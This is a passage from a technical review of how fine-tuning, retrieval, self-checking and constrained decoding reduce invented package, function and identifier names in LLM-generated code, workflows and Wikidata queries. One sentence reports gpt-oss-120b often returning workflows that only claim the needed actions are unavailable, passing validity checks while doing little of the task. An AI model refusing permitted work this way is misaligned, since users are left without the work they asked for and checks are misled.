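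It is hard to tell which packages code needs. A Python `import` line names a module, and the package containing it may have a different name. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They read any installation commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They gave the code back to the same model and asked which packages the code required. They also gave the model the original task and asked which packages would be useful. Then they looked up every name in a copy of the registry from January 2024.

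Of 2.23 million package names in the generated code, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the others. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% on Python. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names recurred every time and 39% never did. A name that recurs every time must have a high probability, and training on correct pairs lowers the probability of such names the most.

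### Three remedies on two models

Spracklen and colleagues then tried to lower the rate for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, one of the better open models in their test, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst. They took the package lists from the first experiment, filtered out the invented names, and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 560,000 responses, each of which paired a task or a code sample with a list of packages. They checked that the names existed but not whether the packages suited the task.

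For retrieval, the researchers built an index of 65,000 statements describing the kinds of questions each package could help with, based on the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. They added the five closest statements to each prompt. For self-checking, they prompted the model to judge whether each package it had named was valid, and had it try again, up to five times, if it judged one invalid.

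| Remedy | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning cut the rate of hallucinated package names by about 84% for DeepSeek and 61% for CodeLlama. DeepSeek's rate fell below that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best unmodified model in the study. For CodeLlama, retrieval came fairly close to fine-tuning without changing the model. Self-checking had almost no effect on CodeLlama because it tended to label any package name valid, real or not.

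### The loss of coding ability

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model much worse at programming. Its score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so DeepSeek solved about 43 fewer and CodeLlama about five fewer. CodeLlama's drop could be chance, but DeepSeek's is too large for that. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as "maintaining code quality", which is wrong for the most effective one.

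In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran the fine-tuned models that Spracklen and colleagues had released. The models ignored instructions about output format so often that one of the tests wouldn't work. Liu, Liu and colleagues also list HumanEval drops from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama. They credit these figures to Spracklen and colleagues, whose published figures are different, so it's unclear who measured the drops. DeepSeek loses 26 or 27 points in both sets of figures, but CodeLlama's loss differs between them.

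The most likely cause is that every training output was a list of package names, so the models practised writing lists hundreds of thousands of times and never practised writing code. The trouble with format instructions fits this explanation. Learning unfamiliar names may also have interfered with what the models already knew, as happened with factual questions, or the training may have gone on too long. Spracklen and colleagues report one fine-tuned version of each model, so their results can't separate these causes. A useful comparison would be to train on complete programs in which every package exists, or to mix ordinary coding examples with the lists.

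### How much of the gain is real?

Spracklen and colleagues describe no separation between training tasks and test tasks, and the overlap may have been large. Before any remedy, the two models had hallucination rates of 16.14% and 26.28% in this test, very close to their Python rates in the first experiment (16.61% and 26.12%), which suggests that the test tasks came from the same pool of about 19,200 tasks per language. With 560,000 training pairs, each task would have appeared about 29 times on average if the pairs covered only Python, and about 15 times if they covered both languages. The fine-tuned models may therefore have been repeating package lists they had already seen for the same task. The experiment doesn't establish that the gain carries over to new tasks, let alone to packages published later.

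Most of the 560,000 pairs must also have come from models other than the one being trained, possibly including GPT-4, because each model produced at most 76,800 package lists in the first experiment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying stronger models, and would have appeared even without filtering out the invented names. Training a third version on the unfiltered lists would have settled this.

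A model can also lower its hallucination rate by recommending only famous packages, even where a less famous one is the right choice. In the first experiment, models that named fewer distinct packages invented fewer of them. Spracklen and colleagues don't report how many packages the fine-tuned models named or whether those packages were useful.

Finally, the way invented packages were counted may have exaggerated the gain. Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `json`, need no installation and so aren't listed on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier studies counted these modules as invented packages. In their own tests, this mistake raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. It also made retrieval look more effective than it was,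 because models given a list of PyPI packages named fewer built-in modules. Retrieval lowered the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5% (13 points) when counted correctly, but from 32.3% to 14.3% (18 points) when counted the old way.

If the filter removed `os` and `json` from the training lists, fine-tuning would have taught the models to stop naming them, which would lower the measured hallucination rate without preventing any real error. The drop from 16% to under 3% is probably too large for this to explain fully, but nobody has recounted the results.

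### Prompting and retrieval without retraining

The wording of a prompt can change the rate of invented package names severalfold. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, invented 8.36% of the Python packages it named when answering ordinary programming questions. When the prompt was a direct request for a package, the rate was 37.09%.

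They then tested three prompting methods on the same model with 20,721 questions. One prompt told the model not to recommend packages that couldn't be successfully requested, and another told it to avoid recommending packages at all. In the third method, which they call Chain-of-Confirmation, the model first answers the question and lists the packages in its answer. For each package separately, it then answers yes or no to whether that exact name exists in the registry. Finally, it rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed. The method never checks the registry itself, so it relies on the model recognising its own mistakes.

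| Prompting method (GPT-4o-mini) | Real packages named | Invented packages named | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,779 | 146 | 7.6% |
| "Only packages that can be requested" | 1,308 | 90 | 6.4% |
| "Avoid packages" | 763 | 46 | 5.7% |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,512 | 57 | 3.6% |

The single prompts mostly made the model name fewer packages, both real and invented. Chain-of-Confirmation removed 61% of the invented names and only 15% of the real ones, but it required several extra calls to the model. A shorter list isn't necessarily worse, since some programs don't need a package.

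In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared seven methods for reducing invented package names without retraining. They tested eight small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. Without any remedy, the models invented 29.7% of packages on average. Retrieval lowered this to 18.1% and gave the best result in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. It cut the rate by 11 percentage points for Python, 23 for Ruby and 25 for Rust, but raised it by 13 for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the JavaScript index or its settings. A team that adds retrieval should therefore measure its effect in each language, even if the retrieval design is the same for all of them.

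The effect of self-checking again depended on the model. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate on Python from 24.5% to 10.8%, but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. Always choosing the most probable token instead of sampling, one of the simplest changes, lowered the overall average to 25.6%. It also scored highest among the methods compared for usefulness, which was judged by whether the recommended packages resembled the one the task was based on.

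When the researchers also tested prompts that asked for a nonexistent package by name, hallucination rates rose sharply. The rate for Mistral 7B, the most reliable model on ordinary prompts, rose by 48 points on average. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, and retrieval cut Gemma 3 4B's rate on Python from 77.2% to 11.4%. Methods that only changed how the model chose its tokens helped little, because the invented name was already in the prompt.

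### Rust and the newer commercial models

Most of these results come from small or old models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested three leading commercial models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus) and three open models on 2,794 tasks in Rust, whose packages are called crates. The researchers classed 22.23% of the crate names in the resulting code as invented. Gemini had the lowest rate (16.18%) and Claude the highest (26.90%), and the commercial models did slightly worse than the open ones. Neither model size nor sampling randomness made a clear difference.

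About 45% of these invented crates were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that Zheng and colleagues say the code treated as separate packages. Some may not be errors, because a Rust program that has imported `std::thread` can correctly write `thread::spawn`. The study's extraction rule takes the word before the double colon as a crate name, and the researchers don't mention checking for earlier imports. Five of the ten most frequent "invented crates" are ordinary type names with a stray `t` in front, such as `tu32` and `thashset`, apparently because the extraction program misread a tab character, often written `\t`. If so, the true rate is well below 22%, and the study is weak evidence that the 2025 models still invented packages often.

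The same problem may explain why the remedies seemed to fail. Zheng and colleagues tried retrieval and self-checking on the three open models. Self-checking lowered the rate by two to three points. Retrieval changed it by less than two points and raised it slightly for one model. Djire and colleagues, however, found a 25-point improvement from retrieval in the same language. They asked for a list of packages, and a search can supply the right names. Zheng and colleagues extracted names from finished code, where a list of real crates can't fix a misplaced module or a misread tab.

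### PackMonitor: allowing only real names

The remedies so far make invented names less likely. Liu and colleagues made them impossible in one particular place, with a form of constrained decoding that they published in February 2026. PackMonitor works on an unmodified model, in four steps:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the software turns the registry's list of names (706,618 for PyPI) into an automaton. This is a structure that reads a name one character at a time and keeps track of which real names the text could still become. Building it takes about four seconds, and the software can then store it and load it in under a tenth of a second.
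2. While the model writes, a parser follows the text. It does nothing during explanations and ordinary code, and switches the restriction on only after an installation command such as `pip install`.
3. Before each token of the package name, the software works out which tokens would keep at least one real name within reach. Since a token can contain several characters, it runs each candidate through the automaton character by character. It blocks every other token by setting its logit to minus infinity.
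4. A space or line break, which ends the name, is allowed only if the characters so far spell a complete name on the list. The process then starts again for the next package in the command.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024, using tasks that another model generated during the test. The unmodified models invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they named. With PackMonitor, the rate was zero for all five, and responses took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores didn't change, because the software does nothing until an installation command appears.

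As with any list of permitted names, the guarantee is only that the package exists. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model writes `google-protobuf` to install Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google. That name isn't on the list, and the real package is called `protobuf`. Suppose the model has already written `pip install google-` and gives `protobuf` a probability of 90%, `auth` 6% and `cloud` 4%. If no real name begins with `google-protobuf`, the software blocks that token, and the probabilities rise to 60% for `auth` and 40% for `cloud`. The model can't go back and delete `google-`, so it will probably install `google-auth`, a real package for signing in to Google services. Because the installation succeeds, the mistake is harder to notice than if it had failed.

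Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. They found that models named broadly similar numbers of packages with and without PackMonitor, although CodeLlama named 1,514 with it and 1,004 without. They didn't check whether any of the packages suited the task. A shorter, hand-picked list would at least exclude obscure or untrustworthy packages.

The restriction also misses names outside installation commands, such as an invented module in an `import` line. A developer who sees the resulting error may search for a package of that name. The list needs regular updates too, since the software blocks real packages published after the last update. Still, updating a list is far easier than retraining a model, and it doesn't affect the model's ability to write code. This is a strong argument against fine-tuning as the main defence for package names, where a complete public list exists.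 To be worth using here, fine-tuning would have to improve the choice among real packages, which none of these studies tested.

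## Automation workflows at Microsoft and ServiceNow

The full list of Python packages is public, and the popular ones are familiar to models. Far less familiar are the functions in a company's workflow software, which can number in the thousands and change often, and customers can add their own. Microsoft and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, have both fine-tuned models to write workflows from plain-language requests. The fine-tuned models usually did at least as well as larger models that were only prompted. But when a request needed functions missing from the fine-tuning data, the results depended heavily on whether the prompt supplied their names.

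### Fine-tuned Codex against prompted GPT-4

In a 2024 comparison, Bassamzadeh and Methani used LoRA to fine-tune Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 67,000 pairs of requests and workflows. Microsoft's users had built the workflows, which used about 700 functions, and GPT-4 had written a request for each. They compared the fine-tuned model with an unmodified GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a search added similar examples to each of GPT-4's prompts. Those examples came from a large pool of pairs produced in the same way, so the prompting approach also required collecting data.

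The test used 1,000 more pairs that people had checked. The researchers counted parse failures and, among the workflows that parsed, those with an invented function or parameter name. They also scored how similar each workflow's function calls were to the correct sequence, from 0 to 1. A workflow that doesn't parse or that contains an invented function scores 0. An invented parameter doesn't lower the score, although it causes an error when the workflow runs.

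The table shows how GPT-4 with 20 examples in its prompt differed from the fine-tuned model. The function definitions added to the prompt vary by row.

| Definitions in GPT-4's prompt | Similarity | Parse failures (points) | Invented function names (points) | Invented parameter names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions used in the examples | 0 | −5.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Functions that resemble the request | −0.01 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +6.8 |
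| Both | 0 | −2.7 | +0.9 | +2.0 |

With both kinds of definition, GPT-4 matched the fine-tuned model on similarity. It invented slightly more names, but its output parsed more reliably. The difference in invented function names is about nine workflows in 1,000, which could be chance. Bassamzadeh and Methani published only differences, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuned model invented function names in 1% of its workflows or 10%.

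GPT-4 produced the most usable workflows when its prompt defined only the functions in the examples. Out of every 100 workflows, 5.3 more of GPT-4's could be parsed than the fine-tuned model's, but nearly two of those had invented function names, leaving about 3.5 more usable ones. The two models' workflows had the same average similarity to the correct answers. Since unusable workflows score 0, GPT-4's usable ones must have been slightly less similar.

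GPT-4 came this close only because the researchers put a lot of work into the prompt. With an ordinary search model, raising the number of examples from five to 20 lowered the share of workflows with invented function names by 7.3 points and the share with invented parameters by 15.2. Adding more than 20 helped little more. The researchers also trained the search model to treat two requests as similar if their workflows call the same functions, even if the wording differs. With five examples, this alone cut the share of workflows with invented function names by 3.5 points.

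The simplest prompt had five examples, an ordinary search and no definitions. Adding up the published differences suggests that it led to invented function names about 12 percentage points more often than fine-tuning did, and to invented parameters about 23 points more often. A team that tried only this prompt would have concluded that fine-tuning was far better.

Adding function definitions to the prompt didn't always help. When the only definitions came from a search for functions similar to the request, GPT-4 invented parameters 6.8 points more often than the fine-tuned model did. Bassamzadeh and Methani suspect that too many descriptions can confuse a model. Another possible reason is that these definitions often described functions that none of the examples used, so GPT-4 hadn't been shown how to fill in their parameters.

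### Functions left out of the training data

A month later, Bassamzadeh and Methani (2024), in *Plan with Code*, simulated Microsoft adding new functions. They chose ten functions, removed every workflow that used any of them from the training data, fine-tuned Codex again, and tested it on 136 requests that needed those functions. GPT-4 could still retrieve the functions' definitions through its search.

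GPT-4's similarity score was now 0.07 higher than the fine-tuned model's, and its rate of invented function names was about two points lower. But its output failed to parse 12.2 points more often, and it invented parameters 13.1 points more often. The researchers attribute the parse failures to poor examples. The search had no workflows that used the new functions, so it returned only loosely related ones. GPT-4 could take the function names from the definitions, but these didn't show how to write the surrounding code. Because a parse failure scores 0, GPT-4's lead on the workflows that did parse must have been larger than 0.07.

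The fine-tuned model had no access to the ten names, yet it invented function names only about two points more often than GPT-4. It probably used real functions from its training data instead, which would explain the low similarity. If so, most of its errors were valid but wrong output, which the rate of invented names does not count.

The comparison was also unequal because only GPT-4 received function definitions. It shows that a model without the function names does worse than one with them. A fine-tuned model that had learned to read definitions might have combined GPT-4's knowledge of the new functions with Codex's better syntax. The researchers also removed only ten functions, so the results may depend on which ten they chose.

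### A smaller and faster model

Nair and colleagues, including Methani, returned to fine-tuning in April 2026, mainly because the GPT-4 system was slow. They added about 22,000 expert-curated pairs to the 46,000 workflows sampled from production and trained several small models on the combined set. The best was Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives its results on 1,000 test requests. The last column includes workflows with invented functions.

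| Model | Examples in training inputs | Examples in test prompts | Similarity | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | – | 5 | 0.70 | 2.1% |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 0.72 | 1.9% |

Mistral failed on 39 requests when its training inputs contained no examples, and on 14 to 19 when they did. That drop is too large to be chance. It also appeared when the test prompts contained no examples, so the model had learned something lasting in training. But the examples may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers enriched about 23,000 of the training inputs with material that included a list of the functions in the correct workflow and a GPT-4o summary of its steps. Those hints come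 from a finished workflow, which a live request doesn't have.

Mistral's 14 to 19 failures are at best a slight improvement on GPT-4's 21. The difference in speed was much clearer. In a trial deployment, the median request took 13 seconds with GPT-4 and 1.3 seconds with Mistral. Both systems had a 2.2% failure rate in the trial.

The additions to the training inputs included a fixed instruction not to make up values for missing parameters. If the training data paired this instruction with the weather workflow that included Seattle without the user requesting it, that example taught the model to ignore the instruction.

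The team built the test requests in largely the same way as the training requests, so the scores mostly measure how well the model handles new wording and some new combinations of functions. Nair and colleagues found that the main causes of failure were unseen combinations of functions, invented functions and very long workflows.

### Adding pairs for one product

The most striking result concerns a document-signing product that was rare in the training data. Its developer supplied 16 pairs. Nair and colleagues used 12 for training and four for testing, then asked GPT-4o to reword the requests, which gave them 64 training pairs and 16 test requests. (Their results table lists 12 test requests.)

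| Training pairs for the signing product | Similarity on its requests | Similarity on 1,000 general requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 64, reworded and enriched | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 64, with a tag naming the product | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Twelve pairs among 68,000 had almost no effect, but the 64 pairs raised similarity sharply without harming general performance. In one example, the model had invented a function, `CreateHook`, for saving signed agreements to Google Drive. After the additional training, it used the real one, `CreateWebhookForAgreementSignedEvent`, with the right parameters.

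But the test is very small, and all its requests are rewordings of four originals, so a score of 0.53 could largely reflect success on two workflows. Chance could easily produce the rise from 0.53 to 0.65. With the tag, one of the 12 outputs failed to compile.

The 64 pairs are also rewordings of the original 12, so the third row adds no new workflows to the second. The model trained on the same ones about five times as often, with more varied wording and extra context. Repetition may have mattered most, since models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. However, all three changes happened at once, and the experiment can't show how many pairs a new product needs.

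The tag addressed a different problem. Nair and colleagues found that the model confused similar services, such as Outlook and Hotmail. The experiments with invented place names would lead us to expect this sort of interference. A tag at the start of the request makes requests for different services look less alike.

The results also don't include GPT-4 on the signing requests, or Mistral with the product's function definitions in its prompt. Adding those definitions might have improved Mistral just as much without retraining, a possibility that ServiceNow designed its system around.

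### Training a model to use names from the prompt

ServiceNow's customers choose from tens of thousands of workflow steps and can create more. Fine-tuning a separate model for each customer would be expensive, so the company trained one model to work with whatever names a search puts in its prompt.

*Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes an early version. The workflows are JSON files that list the steps, the event that triggers them and sometimes a database table. Annotators wrote requests for about 4,000 workflows from internal deployments, and simple rules generated about 1,000 more examples. The researchers fine-tuned models from StarCoderBase, a family of open code models, on 2,867 of these examples.

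They first trained a small search model to match requests with step and table names. Its recall for steps, the share of needed steps found among its fifteen closest matches, rose from 43% to 74%. They then put suggested names at the top of each training prompt. One prompt is a request for a workflow that logs the time of each new issue and copies the issue to another table. The list above the request contains `log`, `update_record` and `create_record`. The model that writes the workflow learns to copy the names it needs, `log` and `create_record`, and leave out `update_record`.

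The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version. "Step overlap" compares the generated steps with the correct ones, ignoring their order. The expert requests came from 157 simulated uses of the product.

| Test | Names suggested in training | Names suggested in test | Invented steps | Invented tables | Step overlap | Correct trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert requests | No | No | 13.7% | 20.6% | 0.67 | 55% |
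| Expert requests | Yes | Yes | 1.9% | 4.2% | 0.67 | 66% |
| Five unfamiliar deployments | Yes | Yes | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.71 | 65% |
| Five unfamiliar deployments | Yes | No | 2.0% | 42.8% | 0.63 | 54% |

Every model in the table had learned to write valid JSON, but with fine-tuning alone, the models still invented many names. Without suggestions, the versions with 1 billion and 15.5 billion parameters both invented about 16% of steps, so a larger model didn't help. We would expect this if step names are arbitrary and a model can't work them out by reasoning.

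On the expert requests, suggestions removed most of the invented steps and improved the choice of trigger by 12 points, but they didn't increase the overlap with the correct steps. The model apparently often chose a real but unsuitable step where it would otherwise have invented one. That may still be an improvement, because a real step at least runs, but a user who doesn't check the workflow may not notice the mistake.

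The five unfamiliar deployments belonged to other users of the platform. Between 7% and 76% of their steps didn't appear in the training data. In the deployment with 76%, the model still invented only 2% of steps and reached an overlap of 0.61. It had learned to use names it had never seen, as long as the prompt contained them. A few common steps make up much of every workflow, which makes these rates look better. Of the distinct step names it used in each of the five deployments, the model invented between 3% and 13%.

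When the researchers withheld the suggestions, the invented-step rate hardly changed. The model used far fewer different steps and kept to those it had seen in training, but it invented 43% of table names. Its narrower choice of steps supports the same explanation for Microsoft's fine-tuned Codex, which also invented few names when it lacked the right ones. A low rate of invented steps therefore doesn't show that a model can handle an unfamiliar system, and a model trained to rely on suggestions may do badly if the search fails.

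The search missed about a quarter of the steps it should have found. Yet the training prompts always contained every uncommon step that the correct workflow needed, so the model was never trained on incomplete lists. In one case the search missed `send_slack_message`, and the model used the common step `send_notification` instead. The researchers propose splitting a long request into parts and searching for each one separately. Training on some incomplete lists might also help, particularly if the correct output marked the missing step.

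### Fine-tuning and prompting with the same suggestions

In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting, which the 2024 study had not done, and used a more capable system. They fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 1,512 real workflows and 766 simpler ones they wrote themselves. The prompted models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025. Every model received suggested names from the same kind of search.

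The model first writes an outline of the workflow, with a name for each step and a short note on the part of the request it serves. For each step that takes inputs, the search then uses the note to find suitable tables, columns and values, and the model fills in the inputs. A workflow with five steps can therefore need six calls to the model.

The researchers score a workflow by representing it as a tree, with steps inside a loop branching off from the loop. They count the additions, deletions and changes needed to turn it into the correct tree, then convert the count into a similarity score. The fine-tuned model scored 7.2 points higher than the best prompted model on 108 requests from expert users, and 12.4 points higher on 1,072 workflows from ten customer deployments with unfamiliar steps and tables. An ordinary chat version of the same 12-billion-parameter model did poorly on both, so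 the training helped a model of this size.

Retrieval probably explains why the gain survived in unfamiliar deployments. The search supplied a bank's private table names, so the fine-tuned model only had to pick the right ones and put them in the right places, which it had been trained to do on thousands of examples. But the prompted models were given suggestions too, so retrieval can't by itself explain why the fine-tuned model outperformed them.

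The fine-tuned model coped better with incomplete lists of suggested steps. On the expert requests, it scored 77.5 for outlines, compared with 70.6 for Llama and 70.5 for GPT-4o. When the researchers made sure the list contained every step in the correct workflow, the fine-tuned model rose only to 78.8, while GPT-4o rose to 74.7. This cut the lead over GPT-4o from about seven points to four, so better search would help prompted models more than the fine-tuned one.

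The fine-tuned model also learned to add steps that ServiceNow's users leave unstated. For example, a request to look up incident tasks and close them implies a loop over the tasks and an update to each one. On such requests, the model scored 65.1, compared with 58.5 for GPT-4o and 57.6 for Gemini. The annotators had deliberately included requests like this in the training data. A prompted model could learn to add these steps from examples of finished workflows, which had helped GPT-4 so much at Microsoft. ServiceNow's long prompts included detailed rules and some examples of constraints, but the search supplied names, not similar workflows. With a search like Microsoft's, the prompted models might have come closer to the fine-tuned model's score.

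The fine-tuned model had its 12.4-point lead on ten deployments where the names were unfamiliar but the requests were of a familiar kind. Annotators had written these requests to describe finished workflows, as they had for most of the training set. The expert users wrote their own requests, often for unfinished workflows, and every model did worse on those. The expert test was less familiar in this respect, and the fine-tuned model's lead was smaller there, so the 12.4-point lead doesn't show that the model does best when everything is new.

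The scoring may also favour the fine-tuned model. It allows only one correct answer for each request and requires text inputs to match exactly, so a model that has learned ServiceNow's usual phrasing scores higher than one that says the same thing differently. The scores agreed well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.78), but the researchers checked only 30 workflows, all from the fine-tuned model, so this result can't show whether the scoring is fair to the other models.

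### Loops, parallel branches and error handling

The fine-tuned model lost to Gemini 2.0 Flash on workflows with more complicated logic. The averages in this table come from the expert requests.

| Feature of the request | Fine-tuned Mistral Nemo | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, parallel branches and error handling | 63.8 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Complicated inputs, such as several conditions | 67.3 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
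| Features specific to ServiceNow | 66.8 | 61.6 | 54.6 |

The model often left out steps that a structure depends on. It would write a loop over a set of records without the step that looks the records up, or a parallel section with only one branch. The individual scores are uncertain because the samples are small, with 22 requests for loops, ten for parallel branches and five for error handling. But Gemini led on all three, and the 2024 model had made similar mistakes, in one case leaving out error handling when the request included the word "try".

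These results fit the distinction between arbitrary facts and regular patterns. Loops and error handling work similarly in most programming languages, so a large general model has already learned them and can apply them in a new format. A 12-billion-parameter model has less general knowledge, and a few thousand workflows provide limited examples of complex logic. Retrieval as ServiceNow used it doesn't help with that logic, because it supplies the names of steps but not their arrangement. The fine-tuned model did best on ServiceNow's own features, which are arbitrary and can't be inferred from general programming knowledge.

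A workflow can also score high on similarity despite a fatal mistake, such as an "else" without an "if". Marquez Ayala and colleagues therefore counted workflows that broke a basic rule. On the expert requests, 17.3% of GPT-4o's workflows and 12% of Llama's did so. Gemini made fewer such errors than the fine-tuned model. Scoring every broken workflow as 0 puts GPT-4o well behind Gemini, although the two were about equal before, and the fine-tuned model still leads overall.

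### Newer models that check and repair their work

Models have improved a great deal since these comparisons. Recent workflow systems also let a model correct its mistakes, which gives a model without fine-tuning another way to produce valid output in a private language.

*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, November 2026) reports on two such systems at Digibee, a company whose software connects business systems. Both use Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 without fine-tuning. In the newer one, Sonnet plans the workflow from a catalogue of available components. Haiku then fills in each step separately, with the definition of that step's component in its prompt. A validator checks the result, a test run follows, and the software sends each error back to the step that caused it.

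In mid-November, between 93% and 100% of the workflows from both systems were valid and ran, depending on the set of cases. This is impressive because the customer workflows typically had around 60 steps, and the models' training data contained little or none of the language. But the test runs used simulated services and followed only the path without errors. The models also received a detailed specification and an outline of the branches and loops. A ServiceNow user who types one sentence supplies neither, so the model has to work out the logic.

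Repeated correction takes time and money. The older Digibee system passed 79% of one set of 21 cases in October and 97% three weeks later, after developers had allowed it more rounds of correction, though the test environment had also changed. The system's cost per case rose by a factor of 1.8. Validators can also make mistakes. Digibee's sometimes rejected correct references to variables, and during development, attempts to fix every reported error damaged steps that had been right.

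Valid workflows don't necessarily do what users want. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, tested six unmodified models on 29 real requests to an IBM product. Their system retrieves component names, checks the output and repairs errors. When a model wrote the whole workflow at once, between 32% and 83% of the workflows were valid. When it wrote the variables first, then the main steps, then the steps inside loops and conditions, the range rose to 74–98%.

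Wrenn and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the valid workflows met the request. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, satisfied 55% of requests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate of valid output, 98%, and the lowest rate of satisfied requests, 7%. It often wrote a workflow that contained only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable, and a validity check can't determine whether such a refusal is justified.

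*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for stronger models. Its prompt described all 20 available kinds of step, so no model had to recall or search for a name. The study tested 15 models, none trained specifically for the task, on workflows that users revised over several rounds. About 80% of the workflows from Gemini 3 Pro, the best performer, passed checks of format and logic, and its workflows handled 60% of the test cases correctly. Letting GPT-5.2 retry and repair its output added six points to its score of 47%. Even with every name in the prompt, the models often connected steps wrongly or misunderstood what a step could do.

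Training and prompting can also handle different parts of one output. GitHub Actions automates tasks such as testing code, and each step runs either a ready-made action, which has a fixed name, or a script. In *FLOWSTEP*, Huang, Lin and Kashiwa (2026) trained a small model to choose among 332 common actions and prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the scripts. The system predicted 51% of steps exactly, compared with 38% for an older fine-tuned model that wrote both actions and scripts. The small model can't invent an action because it only selects from a list, but this also prevents it from choosing new or rare ones.

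None of these newer studies compares a current prompted model with a fine-tuned one on the same private workflow language, so it's unclear whether ServiceNow's lead would hold. Speed may be the more lasting reason to fine-tune. Mistral typically answered in 1.3 seconds on Microsoft's workflows, while Digibee's newer system took about five to eight minutes per workflow and IBM's averaged between 34 seconds and two and a half minutes, depending on the model. Microsoft's workflows are much shorter than Digibee's, which accounts for some of the difference, but a waiting user would still notice it.

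## Wikidata queries and diagnosis codes

A model can sometimes guess the name of a workflow function because the name is readable. A database query or a medical bill may need an identifier such as P915 or E11.9, and a model can't infer P915 from the phrase "filming location". Fine-tuned models did well with such identifiers when they wrote ordinary names and software looked up the numbers, or when they had trained on the complete list and the input closely matched an entry. Neither approach was enough for hard questions or real clinical notes, where a model must first work out what to look up.

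### WikiSP: names in place of numbers

Wikidata is a public database of facts about more than 100 million people, places and other things. Each item has a number beginning with Q, and each property, such as "manufacturer", has a number beginning with P. Programs query the database in a language called SPARQL. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, give the example "What car models does GM make?" In standard SPARQL, the query can be written like this:

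```
SELECT DISTINCT ?model WHERE {
  ?model wdt:P176 wd:Q81965 .
  ?model wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q3231690 .
}
```

The first condition finds everything that General Motors manufactures. The second keeps only instances of "automobile model" or of one of its subclasses. The researchers, at Stanford, replaced most of the numbers with names:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?model WHERE {
  ?model wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965 .
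  ?model wdt:instance_of/wdt:subclass_of* wd:automobile_model .
}
```

The query still identifies General Motors by its number because the model doesn't have to remember it. A separate program, called an entity linker, finds the things that a question mentions and puts their numbers in the prompt. If the linker misses something, the model can write the question's words for it in place of the number, and software looks them up.

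The team built WikiSP by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 2,431 pairs of questions and queries. Its queries returned exactly the right answers for 65.5% of the test questions. On a separate set of questions used during development, it scored 75.6%, while a version that kept the numbers for properties and classes scored 73.6%. The difference is about nine questions out of 454, which could be chance. Removing the entity linker lowered the score by about nine percentage points.

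This doesn't mean that numbers are easy to learn, because the questions are mostly simple ones from Google's search suggestions and probably rely on a few common properties that recur throughout the training pairs. People and places far outnumber properties, and the linker supplied most of their numbers in both versions.

### What "hallucinate less" refers to

Xu and colleagues compared their system with GPT-3 answering the questions from memory, without any query. They didn't test whether a fine-tuned model invents fewer identifiers than a prompted one when both write queries, although the paper's title could suggest that it does. On the development set, GPT-3 alone gave complete answers to 66.4% of the questions, incomplete answers to 26.5% and wrong answers to 7.1%.

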